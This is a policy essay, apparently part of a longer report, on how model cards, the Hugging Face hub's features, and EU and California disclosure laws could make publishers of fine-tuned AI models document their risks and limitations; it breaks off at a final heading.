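Publishers have had a model card template since 2019, and voluntary adoption has achieved a good deal. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found only 24 models with an explicit model card on all of GitHub, and 28 from companies. Two years later, more than 460,000 repositories on Hugging Face had a card of some kind. Sections on risk have not become as common, and most cards still omit limitations. These sections might be even rarer without templates, but no comparable hub without templates exists to test this.

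Whether better templates would help depends on why publishers leave these sections out. They may lack the time, not know what to write, or have no reason to disclose what they know.

Lack of time is the easiest of these to fix, and software has already fixed it for one section. Of the 639 environmental impact sections that Liang and colleagues found in 2022, model-building tools wrote 542 (84.8 percent) automatically. Training software could also fill in the parent model, training method and dataset, because it usually has them on record. But it can't fill in how the finished model responds to a pupil who mentions self-harm unless someone tests that.

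Companies with the staff and skill to test their models and report the results have the same gaps in their documentation, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that AI companies disclose less about their models' risks than about their capabilities. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had published tests of how well their safeguards work, and no company had made such results reproducible.

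Many individual publishers may not know what to write. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people who document generative models on open platforms. Earlier studies had found that company staff generally knew what to document but lacked time and support. Tang and colleagues' interviewees had more basic doubts about whether the norms of responsible AI apply to open-source work at all, which properties of a model they could measure, and who in a chain of publishers should document bias or unintended uses. A template can answer some of these questions. Chae and colleagues' form, for instance, makes whoever modifies the model responsible for new safety tests. But a hobbyist who does not know how to measure a model's biases, risks or limitations needs more guidance than a "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" heading provides.

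Templates are least useful to publishers who have no reason to disclose. The developers whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed gave social impact disclosures low priority unless they helped with product adoption or legal compliance. Those developers worked on foundation models, and hobbyists may have other motives, but most hobbyists have no product to promote. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues analysed 7,902 projects on Hugging Face and found that publishers who evaluated their models were much more likely to document risks. Yet they rated 789 high performers from the hub's largest competitive leaderboard as less accountable. Those publishers presumably had the time and skill to tune a model for a benchmark, but admitting a weakness would not have improved their rank.

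If the person who fine-tuned the homework tutor only lacked time to document it, a drafting program and a one-page form might be enough. But someone who knows that the tutor sends pupils flirtatious messages and doesn't want to disclose it can leave that field blank on any form.

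## The case for action by the hosting platform

Hugging Face decides what happens when a fine-tuner leaves a documentation field blank, even though it can't make the fine-tuner answer honestly. It could put a warning on the model's page, rank the model lower in searches, or refuse to publish it.

The main argument for acting through the hosting platform is that it reaches many publishers at once. The homework tutor's three publishers may be in three different countries, and probably only the laboratory employs anyone who follows AI legislation or reads documentation guidelines. But all three upload to Hugging Face. A change to a default setting there would affect each of them at their next upload, along with the publishers of about 3,000 other models a day, at the 2025 rate.

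The hub also holds much of what an assessor needs. Hugging Face hosts a million datasets as well as models, so a variant, its parent and its training data are often on the same site. The hub's software could also check a repository's version history and warn readers if, for example, the publisher replaced a model's weights in June but last edited the model card in March.

Chae and colleagues suggest that hubs could award safety badges, give well-documented models more visibility, verify the claims in model cards, and require users to acknowledge a model's safety information before downloading it. They also suggest that hubs could delist or remove models with a record of misuse.

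Most of these measures are nudges. Prompts, pre-filled fields, badges and rankings make documentation easier or more attractive, but publishers can ignore them. A condition of upload is stricter because the model doesn't go online until the publisher has met it.

### What Hugging Face asks for now

Hugging Face relies almost entirely on nudges. The table lists the platform's main features, as described in its guide to model cards, *Model(s) Release Checklist* and *Gated models* page.

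| Item | What the hub offers | If the publisher does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A button that inserts the template with placeholders | The model goes online without a card |
| Licence | A menu of common licences, with room for a custom one | The page shows no licence |
| Base model | A field for the parent's name; software infers the type of modification | The page shows no parent |
| Evaluation results | A standard file for scores, which the hub displays | The page shows no scores |
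| Audience | A tag for models unsuitable for some audiences, which adds a message that visitors must click through | Visitors see no message |
| Access | A gate that makes users share their username and email address with the publisher | Anyone can download the model |

Many publishers release models without a model card. In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) counted 2,305,649 models on the hub on 22 December 2025, of which 753,881 (32.7 percent) had no card. Fourteen of the card files they downloaded contained model weights instead of text, averaging 4 gigabytes. Presumably someone had given the wrong file the card's name, and the hub accepted it. Licences are optional, and Chae and colleagues found that even among the 500 most downloaded models, 75 had no explicit licence.

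Warnings don't always stop people from downloading undocumented models. The Hugging Face page for one model with 2 billion parameters shows the warning "empty or missing yaml metadata in repo card" at the top. The model card is empty, but the model had 38 downloads in the last month.

When someone uploads a model card through Hugging Face's programming library, the software first checks it against the hub's validation rules and returns an error if the card fails, according to Hugging Face's *Repository Cards*. This check can catch a badly formatted header, but it can't verify whether a statement about limitations is true.

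Hugging Face has also become more careful about guessing missing information. If a repository had a configuration file and no other clue, the hub used to assume that the model worked with Transformers, the company's own software library. It stopped doing this for repositories created after August 2024, so publishers now have to name the library themselves. Unlike a wrong guess about a library, which soon produces an error message, a wrong guess about a model's safety could go unnoticed for months.

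A newer feature for test scores, still under development, could matter more to assessors. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* lists only three required entries for each score: the dataset, the task and the number. Notes on the test conditions are optional, so a publisher could report a harmfulness score without the temperature or the number of runs. Hugging Face also has to approve each benchmark. Its four examples (GPQA, MMLU-Pro, HLE and GSM8K) test knowledge and reasoning, and none would show how a tutor responds to a pupil who mentions self-harm.

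Anyone can submit a score for someone else's model, and the hub marks it with a "community" badge. A "verified" badge means the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service. However, Hugging Face lets a model's author remove a disputed community score by closing the submission. Authors can also hide results on their own repositories, according to a guide by EvalEval, a coalition of AI evaluation researchers. If a stranger tested the tutor and posted a bad safety score, the fine-tuner could remove it, and later visitors would again see no safety score.

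### Prompting authors while they work

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, tested whether better prompts lead people to write more about risk. They first checked how well Hugging Face's simplest prompt, the "Model card" label on every model's README file, was working. They read 50 cards for models with more than 5,000 monthly downloads and found only one that discussed ethics or bias. (This seems low, since Liang and colleagues found limitations sections in 39 of the top 100 cards in 2022.) On average, the 50 cards covered about as much as GitHub README files with no mention of model cards, so the label alone had apparently changed little.

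The researchers then built DocML, an extension for JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write code and notes in a single document. DocML shows the sections of a model card in a panel beside the code. Moving the cursor over a heading brings up a short description of what belongs there, and links lead to good examples. DocML also connects sections of the card to the code they describe, which makes it easier to check that the two still agree. When the user exports the card, DocML lists any sections that are still empty.

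Sixteen people who had used notebooks and shared at least one model took part in the experiment. Bhat and colleagues told all of them about model cards, then randomly assigned eight to work with DocML and eight to work without it. The participants had two tasks of about 20 minutes each. In the first, they chose between two models and completed a poor model card that contradicted the notebook in three places. In the second, they built a new model and updated the documentation.

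Three people in the DocML group added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race and ethnicity as inputs. Nobody in the other group did. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If three of the 16 participants had been going to write about ethics anyway, a random split would have put all three in the DocML group one time in ten:

C(8,3) / C(16,3) = 56 / 560 = 0.1.

A technical fault also left one of the three without access to DocML until the end of the second task, so the tool may account for only two. DocML did not make the cards more accurate. The DocML group corrected nine of a possible 24 planted contradictions, and the other group corrected ten of 24.

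Bhat and colleagues warn that a laboratory study can't measure the effect of this kind of nudge well, because its participants have just heard about model cards. The nudge might work better on people who have forgotten that model cards exist, or worse on people who see it at every upload and may learn to dismiss it.

Hugging Face would also find it harder than DocML to get good documentation, because it usually reaches people at upload, when they want to be finished. DocML prompts them while they are building a model and still remember what they did. Prompts on Hugging Face's web form also miss anyone who uploads with a script, as people who publish thousands of quantized models presumably do. Hugging Face now offers instructions that let a coding agent handle the upload, the card and the metadata. An agent may fill in the form more thoroughly than a person would, but it won't have information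 about behavior such as a tutor model flirting with pupils unless it asks the fine-tuner.

### Rankings and downloads

Hosting platforms could use rankings to encourage publishers to document their models. Visitors to Hugging Face can sort models by downloads or likes, and the platform tells publishers that more visits and likes move a model up its "Trending" list. If documentation also affected a model's rank, publishers who want attention would have a reason to provide it.

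Popular models tend to have longer cards. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the top tenth of 66,909 models by monthly downloads with the bottom 80 percent, and found a median card length of 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the unpopular one. The overlap was still large, since a randomly chosen popular model would have a longer card than a randomly chosen unpopular one about 65 percent of the time. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to papers. But the two groups hardly differed in how often the metadata named a dataset or reported test results, so a publisher who copied popular models would have little reason to add either.

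This correlation can't show that longer cards attract users, because well-known organisations may both write more and get more downloads. Liang and colleagues tested this directly in November 2022 with 42 models from the hub's 5,000 most downloaded. A Hugging Face employee wrote new cards for them, and 26 models got their cards in one week and 16 in the next. The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added, using 92 similar models with missing or very short cards as a control group.

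Comparing only the 42 models before and after would have credited the cards with anything else that happened in those weeks, such as a general rise in traffic. A difference-in-differences comparison removes such shared changes by subtracting the change in the control group:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before).

Liang and colleagues divided each model's downloads by its own earlier average so that the most popular models didn't dominate the result. In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2 percent for models with new cards and by 2.4 percent for the controls, so the estimated effect was −0.2 percentage points, which is practically zero. In the second batch, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29.0 percent (95 percent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5), while the control group showed no significant change.

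Liang and colleagues' suggestion that the American Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch is not very convincing. The holiday fell on 24 November, less than three weeks after either upload, so it should have affected both batches. It should also have affected the controls, and the method subtracts changes shared with them. The batches had only 26 and 16 models, so chance could explain much of the difference between them. Averaged over all 42 models, the rise was about 12 percent before subtracting the change in the controls.

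Even a clear effect on downloads would not be evidence about safety, because nobody in the experiment tested the models or asked who was downloading them and for what. Suppose an honest card for the homework tutor reported that the tutor flirts with pupils. If schools then stopped downloading it, the card would have been useful, but the drop would have counted as a failure in the experiment. A polished card might also attract more users to an unsafe model. The result matters mainly as an incentive, because Hugging Face could tell publishers that 40 minutes of writing might bring them more users.

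Many publishers probably wouldn't respond to the incentive of a higher rank. Wu and colleagues started with 967,002 models that were at least six months old and about 300 megabytes, and only 6.9 percent had two or more likes. The publishers of the rest either don't care about attention or have little hope of getting it. Also, if the hub gave a higher rank to any card with a safety section, publishers could generate one in seconds with a drafting program.

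### What software can fill in by default

A platform does not have to persuade people to use a default, because they only have to leave it in place. The environmental impact sections in model cards from 2022 are the best example. Hugging Face's training tools wrote 542 of them, 374 by AutoNLP and 168 by AutoTrain, and the text matched the tools' templates exactly. People apparently wrote the other 97 themselves, in 0.3 percent of all model cards.

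Software can do this well because a model's emissions follow from things it can record:

emissions = energy used × emissions per unit of energy.

For example, a 300-watt graphics card that runs for ten hours uses 3 kilowatt-hours. If the local power grid emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the run emits 1.2 kilograms. The publisher doesn't need to know any of these figures.

Training software can automatically record a model's dataset or parent model, but it cannot measure the model's risk. A hub could run a standard set of harmful requests on every upload and publish the score, but this testing would have its own costs and weaknesses. Until someone does this, an automatically generated safety section can only give general warnings or be left blank. Laufer and colleagues found many automatically generated cards among variants, which shows how widely such text can spread.

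Defaults could preserve safety information that already exists. Chae and colleagues propose machine-readable labels and hub software that carry a record of a model's heritage through each round of fine-tuning and redistribution. When a publisher names a parent model, the hub could copy the parent's usage restrictions and known failures into a separate box, with a note that nobody has retested them on this variant. Visitors to the tutor's page would then see the laboratory's restrictions even if neither of the later publishers had mentioned them. However, this would require publishers to name the parent, and that field is also optional.

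### A question that publishers must answer

None of these measures would trouble someone who is determined to leave a field blank. A condition of upload could, if it required an answer that takes seconds to give. Suppose that Hugging Face refused to publish a model until its uploader had chosen one of these statements:

- I tested this exact file for safety, and the results are on the card.
- I tested it, but I am not publishing the results.
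- I have not tested it.

Unlike the buyers in Grossman's apple market, visitors to a hub don't know whether a publisher has a result to hide. They could find out if the hub asked publishers whether they had tested each model, provided that publishers answered truthfully. Someone who quantizes models in bulk could write "not tested" into the upload script once, and that answer would be accurate for every upload.

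Some people would lie on the form, and a false "not tested" is hard to disprove. But the fine-tuner who wants to hide the tutor's behaviour can currently just say nothing, which many people find easier than lying. The form would also need a second question about failures the publisher has already noticed, because the fine-tuner might not count a month of daily use as a test.

Hugging Face couldn't check every answer by hand. Uploaders created 1,145,805 models in 2025, and reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 191,000 hours, or nearly 100 people working full time for a year. Reviewing only the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads would take about 16,000 hours, or eight people. Hugging Face could let anyone publish a model freely, then ask for more documentation once it passes 100 downloads. This would spare most hobbyists the extra work and still cover the models whose documentation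 matters to many people.

### Objections to platform rules

The most common worry about compulsory fields is that people will fill them with boilerplate. The empty headings and copied risk sections already on the hub are good evidence that they would. The button that inserts Hugging Face's template with placeholders probably adds to the boilerplate. A rule that every card must have 100 words on limitations would mostly produce filler.

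The objection is weaker for questions with a few fixed answers, because "not tested" is useful however many publishers choose it. The hub could also address copying by automatically labeling paragraphs that are identical to the parent model's, since it has both cards.

Strict rules might also drive uploads elsewhere. Chae and colleagues mention Kaggle, Google's Model Garden and Amazon's Bedrock as other places that distribute models, and a publisher can also put the files on a private server. People who remove safeguards on purpose probably have the strongest motive to leave, and their models might then circulate with even less documentation than now. But a publisher who leaves loses the hub's search, its links from the parent model and most of its audience. Few would give those up to avoid a ten-second question, though more might do so to avoid a compulsory safety test that took several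 hours.

The last objection is that a private company would be setting norms for everyone. Chae and colleagues cite this criticism of the acceptable use policies that AI developers write for their own models, and it applies more strongly to a hub that hosts everyone's models. The planned sale to Nvidia strengthens the objection. Ten of the 500 most downloaded models in Chae and colleagues' sample carry an Nvidia licence, so the new owner would be ranking some of its own models against its competitors'.

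A company that decides which models are safe enough to list has a great deal of power, and awarding badges or ranking models involves some of the same judgement. Asking publishers whether they tested a model involves much less, because readers can decide for themselves what to make of the answer. Hugging Face also already sets norms. Its model list rewards visits and likes, and it does not require a licence, a model card or a named parent model. These rules reflect the company's choices as much as stricter ones would. However, the company made those choices alone, and it or a later owner could drop a disclosure rule just as easily.

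## The case for legal disclosure duties

A legal duty to document models would apply regardless of who owned Hugging Face, including to publishers who moved to a rival site. Its supporters are concerned about publishers who aren't influenced by templates and rankings, such as a fine-tuner who knows that a model behaves badly and would only lose users by admitting it. They argue that such publishers disclose damaging or unflattering facts only if the law requires it and punishes those who don't.

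In a simplified version of this argument, a publisher who cares only about money discloses a fact if

c < p × F,

where c is the cost of disclosure, including lost users, F is the penalty for withholding the fact, and p is the chance of having to pay it. Without a law, F is zero, so the publisher discloses only what costs nothing. If admitting a flaw would lose a company €1 million in sales, a €15 million fine changes the decision once the chance of paying it exceeds one in fifteen. That chance depends on the offence. Anyone can see that a required public document is missing, but a false statement may go unnoticed for years, so penalties should work better against blanks than against lies.

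From August 2025, the EU's AI Act required developers of new general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for another year. This in effect tested a disclosure duty without a penalty. In January 2026, the leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*, while Hugging Face, which also trains its own models, had published a detailed summary. In late August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* still described many companies' summaries as sketchy or missing. These companies had the staff to comply, so lack of time or skill is not a good excuse. It is too early to tell whether fines will work better.

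### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers both AI systems (finished products, such as a homework site with a chat tutor) and the models inside them. Its documentation duties for models apply to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. These duties fall on the provider, the person or company that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

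The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model sets no minimum size, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model normally counts as a GPAI model if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much computation. A model that exceeds the threshold but can only transcribe speech is not a GPAI model, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can be one. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

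Uploading a model to a public hub counts as placing it on the market, and the provider is the developer who uploads it, not the hub. Hugging Face hosts about three million models, but few models are large enough for this rule to matter. When the guidelines came out in July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

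Providers of GPAI models have four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out in full:

| Duty | Main contents | Who receives the document | Does it apply to exempt open-source models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Design, training process, data, computation, energy use | The Commission's AI Office, on request, and national authorities | No |
| Information for downstream providers | Intended tasks, use policy, licence, technical requirements, type and origin of the data | Companies that build AI systems on the model | No |
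| Copyright policy | How the provider respects copyright, including opt-outs from data mining | Nobody in particular; the provider must have a policy and follow it | Yes |
| Summary of training content | Main datasets and scraped websites | The public | Yes |

A developer who wants to assess a model's safety would look first for test results, but the Act requires little disclosure of them. Article 53 includes evaluation results in the technical documentation, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, a copy of the Act's list of minimum contents, calls for a detailed description of them only for models with systemic risk. These are the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they include every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The corresponding list for downstream providers, in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, doesn't mention evaluation results. The information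 must give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, but the model's provider could supply every item on the list without revealing whether anyone had tested how the model responds to a teenager who mentions self-harm.

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which includes a Model Documentation form. The form marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Providers that sign the Code promise to update the form when the facts change. Those that don't sign must find another way to show that they comply.

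The public summary is the only one of the four documents that every developer can expect to read. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the summary should describe the public and private datasets, list all the large public ones, name the web crawlers and give the collection period. It should also list the top 10 percent of the domains that the provider scraped. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

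The Commission designed the summary mainly for copyright holders, and some of them think it lacks detail. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* makes the complaint in its title. The summary is still of some use to a safety assessor. For example, a list of domains could show that a laboratory scraped a forum about extreme dieting, and the developer of a tutor for teenagers might then test the model on that subject first. But the list wouldn't show whether the laboratory trained the model to refuse to give such advice.

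### The open-source exemption

Most of the models that people modify and share on a hub are free to download, so the last column of the table matters. If a GPAI model has a free and open-source licence and no systemic risk, its provider does not have to write the technical documentation or the information for downstream providers. If that provider is outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint a representative there.

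The lawmakers reasoned that open models help research and innovation, and that publishing the weights, architecture and usage information already ensures a high level of transparency. The second reason is weak where safety is concerned, because a developer can run the homework tutor from its published files but has to test it, or find someone who has, to learn how it behaves. The Commission accepts that published weights reveal little about training data, which is why the copyright policy and the public summary remain compulsory.

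The exemption has stricter conditions than many publishers probably realise. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. This rules out "research only" licences and those that require companies with very many users to obtain separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences do. The licence may still include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. Some very popular models don't qualify because they have no licence. The provider also can't make money from access to the model, for instance by offering it only on a site with advertisements.

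The condition of the exemption that could help safety assessors most is that usage information must be public. The law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) that this includes the model's capabilities and limitations as well as technical instructions. By this reading, a laboratory that leaves the limitations off its model card could lose the exemption and have to give the AI Office full technical documentation. If the AI Office enforced this condition, laboratories would have an incentive to fill in a commonly neglected section.

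### When modifying a model creates duties

The Commission treats a person who modifies a GPAI model as the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

A common estimate of the computation for training a language model is

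operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token of text, training takes about two operations per parameter to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of a thousand novels, and the original developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

- Fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁸) = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations
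- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- Threshold: one third of 7.2 × 10²³ = 2.4 × 10²³ operations

The threshold is 50,000 times the computation used for the fine-tuning. On a graphics card that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, the fine-tuning would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, and reaching the threshold would take 19 years. Because the number of parameters cancels out of the comparison, a fine-tuner exceeds the threshold only by using more than a third as much text as the original developer, which here means more than 5 trillion tokens.

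If the fine-tuner doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation the original model took, a fixed threshold applies instead. For a model without systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²², almost 7,000 times the computation used for fine-tuning in the example. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

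The few who do cross the threshold have to document only what they changed, including any new training data, unless the model is one with systemic risk. In that case, they take on the full set of duties for such models and must notify the Commission. It is unclear whether several small modifications by the same person can add up to the threshold, so Orrick, another law firm, advises companies to keep a running total (*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs*, 2025).

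The Commission chose a relative threshold so that the rule would treat large and small models alike, and it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly. That may well be true, but Fraser and colleagues' small fine-tunes also made models less safe. Some of Kadadekar's quantized copies were less safe than the originals too, though making them took little or no training. A measure based on training computation can't detect these losses in safety.

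In the homework tutor example, suppose the laboratory trained its 27-billion-parameter chat model on 36 trillion tokens, as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. That takes about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, enough for the model to count as GPAI but not enough for the presumption of systemic risk. If the licence is open, the laboratory must publish a summary of its training content and have a copyright policy. By the indicative test, neither the fine-tuner nor the person who quantized the tutor has any duties under these rules. The company behind the homework site has its own duty to make sure pupils know they are talking to an AI.

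### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for GPAI models since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These powers apply wherever the provider has its headquarters, and the Commission can fine a provider solely for refusing to supply information, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

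The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents GPAI providers. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. According to Euractiv, the Commission wrote to developers that had not published the training-data form or had ignored its earlier informal copyright questions. The requests come before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

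Some of these first letters therefore concerned missing public documents, which are the easiest violations to spot. The Commission has not named the companies, so outsiders cannot check whether the letters led to better summaries.

The AI Office still prefers to start with informal talks, which the European Commission describes as "a first tool of choice". In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Office's capacity is limited. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise GPAI models by 2030.

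Developers who build on a model can now report its provider through a dedicated, confidential channel. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the channel alongside a complaint tool for the public and a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai, the channel covers failures in technical documentation, copyright policy and cybersecurity.

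A company that pays for access to a commercial model could use the complaint channel if the provider refused to describe the model's limitations. The homework tutor's developer has much less to complain about, because the fine-tuner isn't a provider and an exempt laboratory doesn't owe downstream companies any documentation. The developer could complain about a missing training summary, but perhaps not yet, because providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Those providers don't have to retrain a model or reconstruct lost records if that would be impossible or disproportionate, as long as they disclose and justify the gap.

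The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The rules include requirements on risk management, data governance and technical documentation. The delay doesn't change the duties for GPAI models, but it removes a source of indirect pressure. A company that had to document a high-risk system would have a strong reason to reject a model whose publisher couldn't answer its questions. The high-risk category includes some educational systems, such as those that evaluate what school pupils have learned, so a tutor that also graded schoolwork might have been included.

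### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), published in November 2026, was the first study of how publishers on the hub have responded. It collected about 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and applications, along with user discussions and the short notes attached to repository changes. The repositories dated from before 3 September 2026, a month after the Commission's power to issue fines began, and the cards included edits made up to 27 September.

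The researchers searched this material for the Act's name, abbreviation and number, and two people independently sorted every match into categories. They agreed on 96 percent of the labels and settled the rest by discussion. More than half of the matches were irrelevant or not in English. Many of these matched "AIA", which can stand for the AI Act but is also the international code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands.

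Only 1,394 cards, or 0.033 percent, actually mentioned the Act. Of these, 1,012 were model cards, about one in every 2,000. Almost all of those model cards (955) contained statements about compliance or who was responsible for it. These statements, often only a sentence or two, give a safety assessor almost no information. Some publishers asserted that they complied, and others told users to make sure that they did. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that the statements are more about who is responsible for compliance than how anyone achieves it.

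In nine cards, publishers claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One argued that a model was not a GPAI model because of the 10²³ threshold, apparently unaware that the threshold comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, not the Act.

Elsewhere, the study found only 41 discussions that mentioned the Act, 15 of which alleged a violation. One user started ten of those 15, and in three cases other people reported that user as spam. In one discussion, the publisher of two older image models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, gave the Act's upcoming requirements as one reason for retiring them. Supporters of legal duties should take this drawback seriously, since a publisher can avoid documenting a model by withdrawing it.

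Mojica-Hanke and colleagues see a large gap between the number of models on the hub and the number with documented compliance, and call for immediate action. But their figures don't show that many publishers are breaking the law. Nearly all of the three million models are too small to count as GPAI models or are modifications far below the one-third threshold. A few hundred providers might have real duties, and they could fulfil them on their own websites without naming the Act on a model card. The 1,012 mentions far exceed Epoch AI's count of large models, so most probably come from publishers with no duties as GPAI providers, and some may be copied from a base model's text.

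The study suggests that the Act has not noticeably changed habits across the hub. In September 2026, 66.4 percent of model repositories had a card file, compared with the 67.3 percent that Bajcsy and Keyrouz counted nine months earlier. The Act applies to few of those publishers, so a large increase would have been surprising. A better test would be to list the models above the threshold, check which have a public summary, and repeat the check after the first fines.

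### California's two laws

California's AB 2013, a law on the training data of generative AI, covers anyone who designs, codes, produces or "substantially modifies" a generative AI system or service for public use. The law expressly counts fine-tuning as a substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does or how well it performs. It has no computation threshold and no exemption for open-source models, and it applies whether or not users pay.

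The developer must post a summary of the training data on a website. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. These disclosures would answer some of the questions about the homework tutor that EU law leaves open. The fine-tuner would have to disclose whether the tutoring dialogues contained pupils' personal information and whether an AI system had written any of them, though not necessarily which system. The person who quantized the tutor used at most a little sample text, so would have almost nothing to disclose.

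AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, arguing among other things that the law forces companies to give away trade secrets. In March, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case went on. The law's main weakness is that it contains no penalty. Enforcement would have to rely on more general laws, such as California's unfair competition statute, and a state prosecutor is unlikely to spend much time on an anonymous hobbyist. It is also uncertain whether a model file on a hub always counts as a "system or service".

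California's other law, SB 53, has penalties but covers very few models. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 17 times the estimate for the tutor's original chat model. When developers release a new or substantially modified version of such a model, they must publish a report that includes its intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

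| Law | Does it reach an ordinary fine-tuner? | Must the publisher disclose safety tests to the public? | Specific penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, GPAI duties | Almost never | No | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California AB 2013 | Yes, if the change is material | No | None |
| California SB 53 | No | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, from large companies | Up to $1 million per violation |

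None of these laws would make anyone publish a test of how the 4-bit tutor responds to teenagers.

### The burden on small publishers

Under EU law, hobbyists face little risk of being fined for a paperwork mistake, though opponents worry that the threat of a fine will stop them from sharing models. Hobbyists rarely use close to a third of the original computation, and Freshfields notes that a model counts as placed on the market only if someone makes it available in the course of a commercial activity. A student who uploads a fine-tune for fun probably falls outside the rules on both counts.

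Fear and confusion could still discourage people the law doesn't cover. The publisher who mistook the Commission's guideline for the Act had at least looked up the number. Others may not upload at all, or may add a sentence about compliance just to be safe. Clearer guidance would help, and the hub could provide it at upload. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest an automated check that tells publishers whether they need to report anything.

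AB 2013 imposes more of a burden because it has no exception for individuals. The size of the burden depends on the data. Someone who fine-tuned a model on one public dataset can link to it and answer most of the questions in a few minutes. That isn't possible for someone who combined thirty collections of unknown origin, but a developer would particularly want to know that the origins are unknown if the model is for children.

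### Documents that users never see

Another objection is that the EU's most detailed documents go to the AI Office, and only if it asks for them. The homework tutor's developer will never read them, and a regulator with a small staff won't read most of them either.

There are good reasons to give some information only to a regulator. A full account of the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers, and companies will describe their data more frankly if competitors can't read the description. The Act requires authorities to keep what they receive confidential. Unlike most users, the AI Office can also demand access to a model and compare its behaviour with the paperwork. (Disclosure rules aimed at consumers have often failed in other fields, which is another argument for a reader with expertise and legal powers.)

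This helps only if the regulator checks. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and call for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results. Until it does, p in the inequality at the start of this section will stay low for false statements, even if the fine is large.

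The exemption also means that a company that downloads an open model has no right to the information about limitations that a paying customer of a commercial model would get, even though nobody may be available to answer its questions. It can test the weights itself, which the paying customer usually can't, but few small companies have the expertise. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring providers of open models to publish the downstream information on the model card. This would add little work, since well-kept cards already include much of it, such as the licence, architecture and intended tasks.

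### The gap below the threshold

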